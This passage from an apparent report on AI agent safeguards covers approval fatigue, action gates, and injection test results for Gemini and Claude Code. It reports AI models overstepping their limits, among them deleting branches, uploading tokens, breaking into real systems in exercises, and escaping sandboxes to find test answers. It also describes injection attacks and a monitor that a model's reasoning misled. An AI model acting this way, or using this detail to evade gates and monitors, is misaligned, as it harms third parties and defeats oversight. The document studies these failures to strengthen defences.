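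These rates can't show how often people catch a dangerous action. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of all prompts. It is more suggestive that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual requests. Some of that gap must come from disagreements about how to do the work rather than about safety.

In surveys, many people admit to approving requests without reading them carefully. Of 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action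 without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent said this. People who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Code review records show a similar trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half, and comments on the code fell by 22 percent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of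 the extra approvals.

### Sending people fewer requests

If reviewers tire, a gate that escalates every action to them may be less safe than one that escalates fewer. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to 20 percent. Dangerous actions got through 57 percent of the time when the gate escalated every action, and 42 percent of the time when it escalated 64 percent of actions. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. After 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time against a gate that escalated 88 percent of routine actions, and never against one that escalated 26 percent. Both results follow from the assumed fatigue, so they show that these failures could happen but not how often they do.

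The number of approval requests depends heavily on what the agent may do without asking. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval.

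Users themselves also reduce the number of approval requests, often by removing the protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let the agent run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which permits almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval.

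Setting rules in advance didn't stop users from approving excessive actions in Yan's study. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions case by case. They then approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent among people who had reviewed every action individually. People who had chosen "never" for a type of action weren't asked about it, which may explain part of the difference.

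The content of approval requests matters as well as their number. Dongol proved that approving an exact call is safer than approving a tool, but a prompt that shows the exact command may still not show what the command will do. In 31 of the file-damage reports, the prompt was uninformative, as when a user approves a script without seeing what it will do. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands, or access to secrets, without close review. This is only a correlation, and careful people may simply review both code changes and risky commands closely. For the invoice assistant, a prompt that compares the proposed account with the one on the supplier list would at least give the office manager something to check.

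## What deployed products and incidents show

Companies that sell agents increasingly leave routine checks to software and ask the user only about the most consequential actions. In November 2026, Google described how Gemini, its AI assistant, does this when it browses websites, runs code and works with a user's files. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to find out why an electric bill came to $389, using past bills in the inbox and the utility's website. Google's layers of defence only partly match the three stages of interpretation, fusion and action gating.

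| Layer | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Compute Engine | Runs browsing and code in isolated virtual machines | None, but limits the damage from a missed action |
| Classifiers before the planner | Scan web pages, emails and files for injections | None; a guardian model on inputs |
| Checks in the model | Look for signs of injection as Gemini reads | None |
| Outbound link rules | Restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send data to | Action gate (policy gate) |
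| Policy Guardian | Checks shell commands, scripts and file edits before they run | Action gate (rules first, then a guardian model) |
| Action Safety Agent | Checks actions on websites and in connected apps | Action gate (guardian model, with user confirmation) |
| User takeover | Hands the browser to the user at sign-in pages | None; a person acts instead |

Gemini has several action gates but doesn't separate interpretation from planning. After classifiers scan emails and web pages, the planner reads them directly, so there are no separate readings to fuse.

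Google describes an attack in which an email hides an instruction to send inbox details to an outside link. It expects the classifiers to miss some injections and relies on the link rules, which run outside the model, as a backstop. Those rules would presumably not stop a payment to the wrong account, because the bank's website is a legitimate destination.

The Action Safety Agent covers that case by comparing the user's request, the steps so far and the exact action. It runs even if the user has chosen "always allow" for a tool or site, which limits the harm from the overly broad permissions that many users grant. It asks the user to confirm high-impact actions, so the outcome still depends on how carefully the user reads the confirmation prompt.

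Google built the Policy Guardian partly for mistakes that involve no attacker, such as an overly broad command that Gemini tries after an earlier step fails. The guardian can block the command, ask the user or send feedback so that Gemini tries something safer.

Before launch, Google's testers planted injections in documents, emails and web pages. But Google publishes no attack success rate, for individual layers or for all of them combined, and no over-defence rate. Its account is evidence that a large company considers action gates practical, but it doesn't show how many unsafe actions they prevent.

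### Approving actions automatically in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar design and gives error rates for part of it. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts, and Willison notes that Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. It works as follows:

1. A probe scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning but leaves the text in place.
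2. The agent reads the text and proposes an action.
3. Actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder, run without another check.
4. For other actions, a guardian model gives a quick answer of "block" or "allow".
5. If the answer is "block", the guardian considers the action again, this time reasoning at length.
6. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

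The guardian receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the text the agent has read, so an injection can't reach the guardian directly, and also removes the agent's explanations, so they can't sway the guardian toward approval.

The drawback is that the guardian can't determine where a value came from. If auto mode protected the invoice assistant, the guardian would receive the request to pay Harlow Paper and the transfer to account 41827736, but nothing showing whether the number came from the supplier list or the hidden line. It might block the transfer because the office manager never named the account, but then it would also block the legitimate payment. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", the agent picks the job with the most similar name, and auto mode blocks the cancellation because the user may have meant another one.

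Anthropic tuned the guardian mainly to catch agents that make mistakes or take too much initiative, because its own records contain examples of both. With no attacker involved, agents inside the company have deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computer cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

The company tested the guardian on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees, 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

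| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cuts false alarms about 20-fold but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent per call, a task with 20 calls would have about an 8 percent chance of a false block if the errors were independent, and after such a block the agent usually only has to retry. This rate is far lower than that of the judges in Ge's tests, although employees' everyday calls may be easier to classify.

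With 52 cases, the true miss rate for excessive actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only cases that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guardian detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking for tidier code and has not consented to the agent overwriting the project's history.

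In an outside evaluation that ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, no injection succeeded. But Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher got harmful code to run through a chain of steps that each looked reasonable. The researcher made only a handful of attempts, too few to estimate a success rate, but the chain is a working example of the dangerous combinations that Siu and colleagues describe.

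### Neither product hides untrusted text from its planner

Neither Gemini nor Claude Code is a full dual-LLM or CaMeL-type agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's main agent reads its tools' results, and an injection that takes over this agent may then also get past the guardian. CaMeL lost utility when re-tested on *AgentDyn* and the command line, which suggests a likely reason these products don't isolate the planner.

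Claude Code comes closest to separation when it gives part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. The subagent treats its instructions as the user's request, the same confusion that underlies the boundary laundering described by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions before the main agent sends them. When the subagent finishes, the guardian reviews everything it did and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

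The subagent has tools and returns its findings as free text instead of through a typed field or a vote, so this design falls short of both separated interpretation and fusion.

### Attack success with and without the safeguards

Developers publish the safety test results for each major model in a *system card*. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, compares the results of injection attacks when safeguards were on and when they were off. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests, and ten in the browser test.

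| Test of Fable 5.1 | Safeguard tested | Successful attempts, off → on | Scenarios with a success, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Input probe | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Input probe | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Input probe | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Probe and action gate | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

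In the second row, the probe stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but an attacker with 200 tries still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The pattern was the same for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

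Only the browser test includes the action gate, and it combines the gate with the probe, so the card doesn't show how much the gate contributes. No attack succeeded in 110 scenarios, but the testers wrote the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and did not revise them to get past auto mode. The result is also consistent with attacks working in up to about 2.7 percent of scenarios.

It is also difficult to separate the model's contribution from the safeguards' because Fable 5.1 has a classifier that sends requests it flags as seeking help with hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, the classifier redirected about 64 percent of requests. Every successful attack came from these, not from any of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

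That suggests Fable 5.1 resists injections much better than Opus 4.8, but the comparison isn't fair, because the classifier didn't divide the requests at random and may have let weaker attacks through to Fable 5.1. The figures do show that a safeguard against one danger can increase another, because a classifier meant to prevent hacking passed many of the injected tasks to a more vulnerable model. Anthropic says it is working on this interaction.

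The probe's effect also depends on the model, so a percentage reduction measured on one model can't safely be applied to another. In the same test, the probe cut the share of successful attempts from 90.93 to 18.21 percent against Opus 5, but only from 19.47 to 15.76 percent against Sonnet 5 with its reasoning mode on.

### Comparing developers

The closest thing to a common test is a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, based on public contests in which people try to hijack agents. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) describes one contest in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model was hijacked at least once.

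Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July results in which a single prompt injection attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20 percent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 38 percent. The lower figure probably means that the model's weaknesses are concentrated in certain scenarios, so an attacker who finds one can exploit it repeatedly while other attackers fail.

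Opus 5 scored 2.0 percent within 15 attempts in July, but 4.8 percent in Anthropic's later card. The later test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and it included the switch to older models. On this version, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 percent, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, scored 9.2 percent.

Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* puts the rate of success within 15 attacks at 2.3 and 2.5 percent for two versions of Gemini 4, and at 94.3 percent for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models came close behind Gemini 4. A company that builds an agent on an open model may therefore need much stronger external controls.

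These results can't be credited to the layers Google describes. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may or may not include extra safeguards, but tests Claude without its injection-specific defences.

OpenAI reports a different measure, robustness to indirect injection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives this as 97.13 percent for GPT-6 Sol, a failure rate of 2.87 percent. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI tested the earlier GPT-5.5 only against known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services, which makes the test static. Trębacz and colleagues describe a sandbox and automatic review of actions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This design is much closer to auto mode than to CaMeL.

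### Injections on public web pages

In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections that people had placed on websites. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers searched for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages every month. They then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives.

Google found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, text meant to influence search results, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes an example of pages that tell an assistant to delete all the files on its user's machine. Google thought this simple attack was unlikely to work, and that most of the people writing such pages were individuals experimenting or joking.

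The study probably underestimates the danger to an agent that handles private documents. The archive leaves out emails, pages behind a login and most social media, so the Harlow Paper invoice could not have appeared in it. A search for known patterns also misses injections that read like ordinary office policy, the kind that got past PromptArmor. An injection on a page may never reach an agent, so the number of such pages can't be converted into a rate of unsafe actions.

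### Incidents without a control group

Incident reports show that a failure is possible, but they rarely show how likely it is. Companies choose what to disclose, failed attacks often go unnoticed, and nobody runs a comparison group of similar agents with different defences.

Cross describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as an injection that could extract private data without any action by the user. A person who approves actions can't stop an attack that doesn't trigger an approval request. A defence would need to keep the model that reads outside messages away from private data, or limit the addresses to which the assistant can send anything. Limiting addresses would help only if the attacker couldn't use any of the permitted ones. We can't tell from the vulnerability alone how many people tried to exploit it.

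In four incidents at Anthropic, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's products.

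Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped after it concluded that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit an exercise that had become impossible, but the quit command didn't work, and the model went on to attack an outside system.

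Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in records the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. A failure rate can't be calculated from these totals, because most of the models in those records never had the opportunity to do the same thing.

### Would a gate have stopped them?

These exercises lacked a gate or a network block to keep the models within the permitted machines. A policy gate could have denied connections to any machine not on a list, provided that all traffic passed through it. Somebody would first have had to write that list, because the instructions didn't say which machines were permitted. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolated reading would have had no injection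 to contain, because no attacker had planted instructions.

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through auto mode's guardian:

| Model | Actions the guardian would have denied | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | The model kept trying similar actions, which the guardian blocked again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | The model usually gave up the attack after a block |
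| Internal research model | 7% | The guardian might not have prevented the harm |

The research model's denial rate of 7 percent may be low because the attack looked like the exercise the model was supposed to be doing, and the guardian is instructed not to block legitimate exercises. At that rate, the model would have needed almost 300 actions to reach the limit of 20 denials. It carried out more than 400 between first approaching neighbouring systems and backing away, so the limit might have stopped it, but possibly after the damage.

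A replay is weaker evidence than a real trial because it doesn't show what a blocked agent would have done next. Anthropic continued only a limited number of runs from the point where an action was blocked.

Another safeguard, the classifiers that look for hacking, would have blocked all three attacks. They would also have blocked the exercises, since they reacted within the opening instructions. This over-defence makes them unusable for such tests, and Anthropic doesn't use them there.

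A monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the records, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. This supports auto mode's design, in which the guardian evaluates the agent's actions without seeing its explanations.

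Clearer instructions might also have helped. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7's run at key moments and changed what the model saw. With nothing changed, the model acted against the real company about 69 percent of the time. Evidence that the company was a genuine business barely changed this rate (67 percent). A notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23 percent, and what remained was mostly harmless reading. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, but it was mistaken about what it had permission to do.

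A sandbox isn't always enough either. A week before Anthropic's first report, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Willison (2026) explains that the model was looking for the answers to its own test. A gate placed only inside that sandbox might have failed too.

In tests, later Claude Mythos models went outside their sandbox less often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

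Those improvements came from the model, with no new gate. But the rates depend heavily on the test, since Mythos 5.1 made no escape attempts in a different set of simulated tasks in Anthropic's assessment. Mythos 5.2 also writes more often than earlier Claude models did that it suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict.
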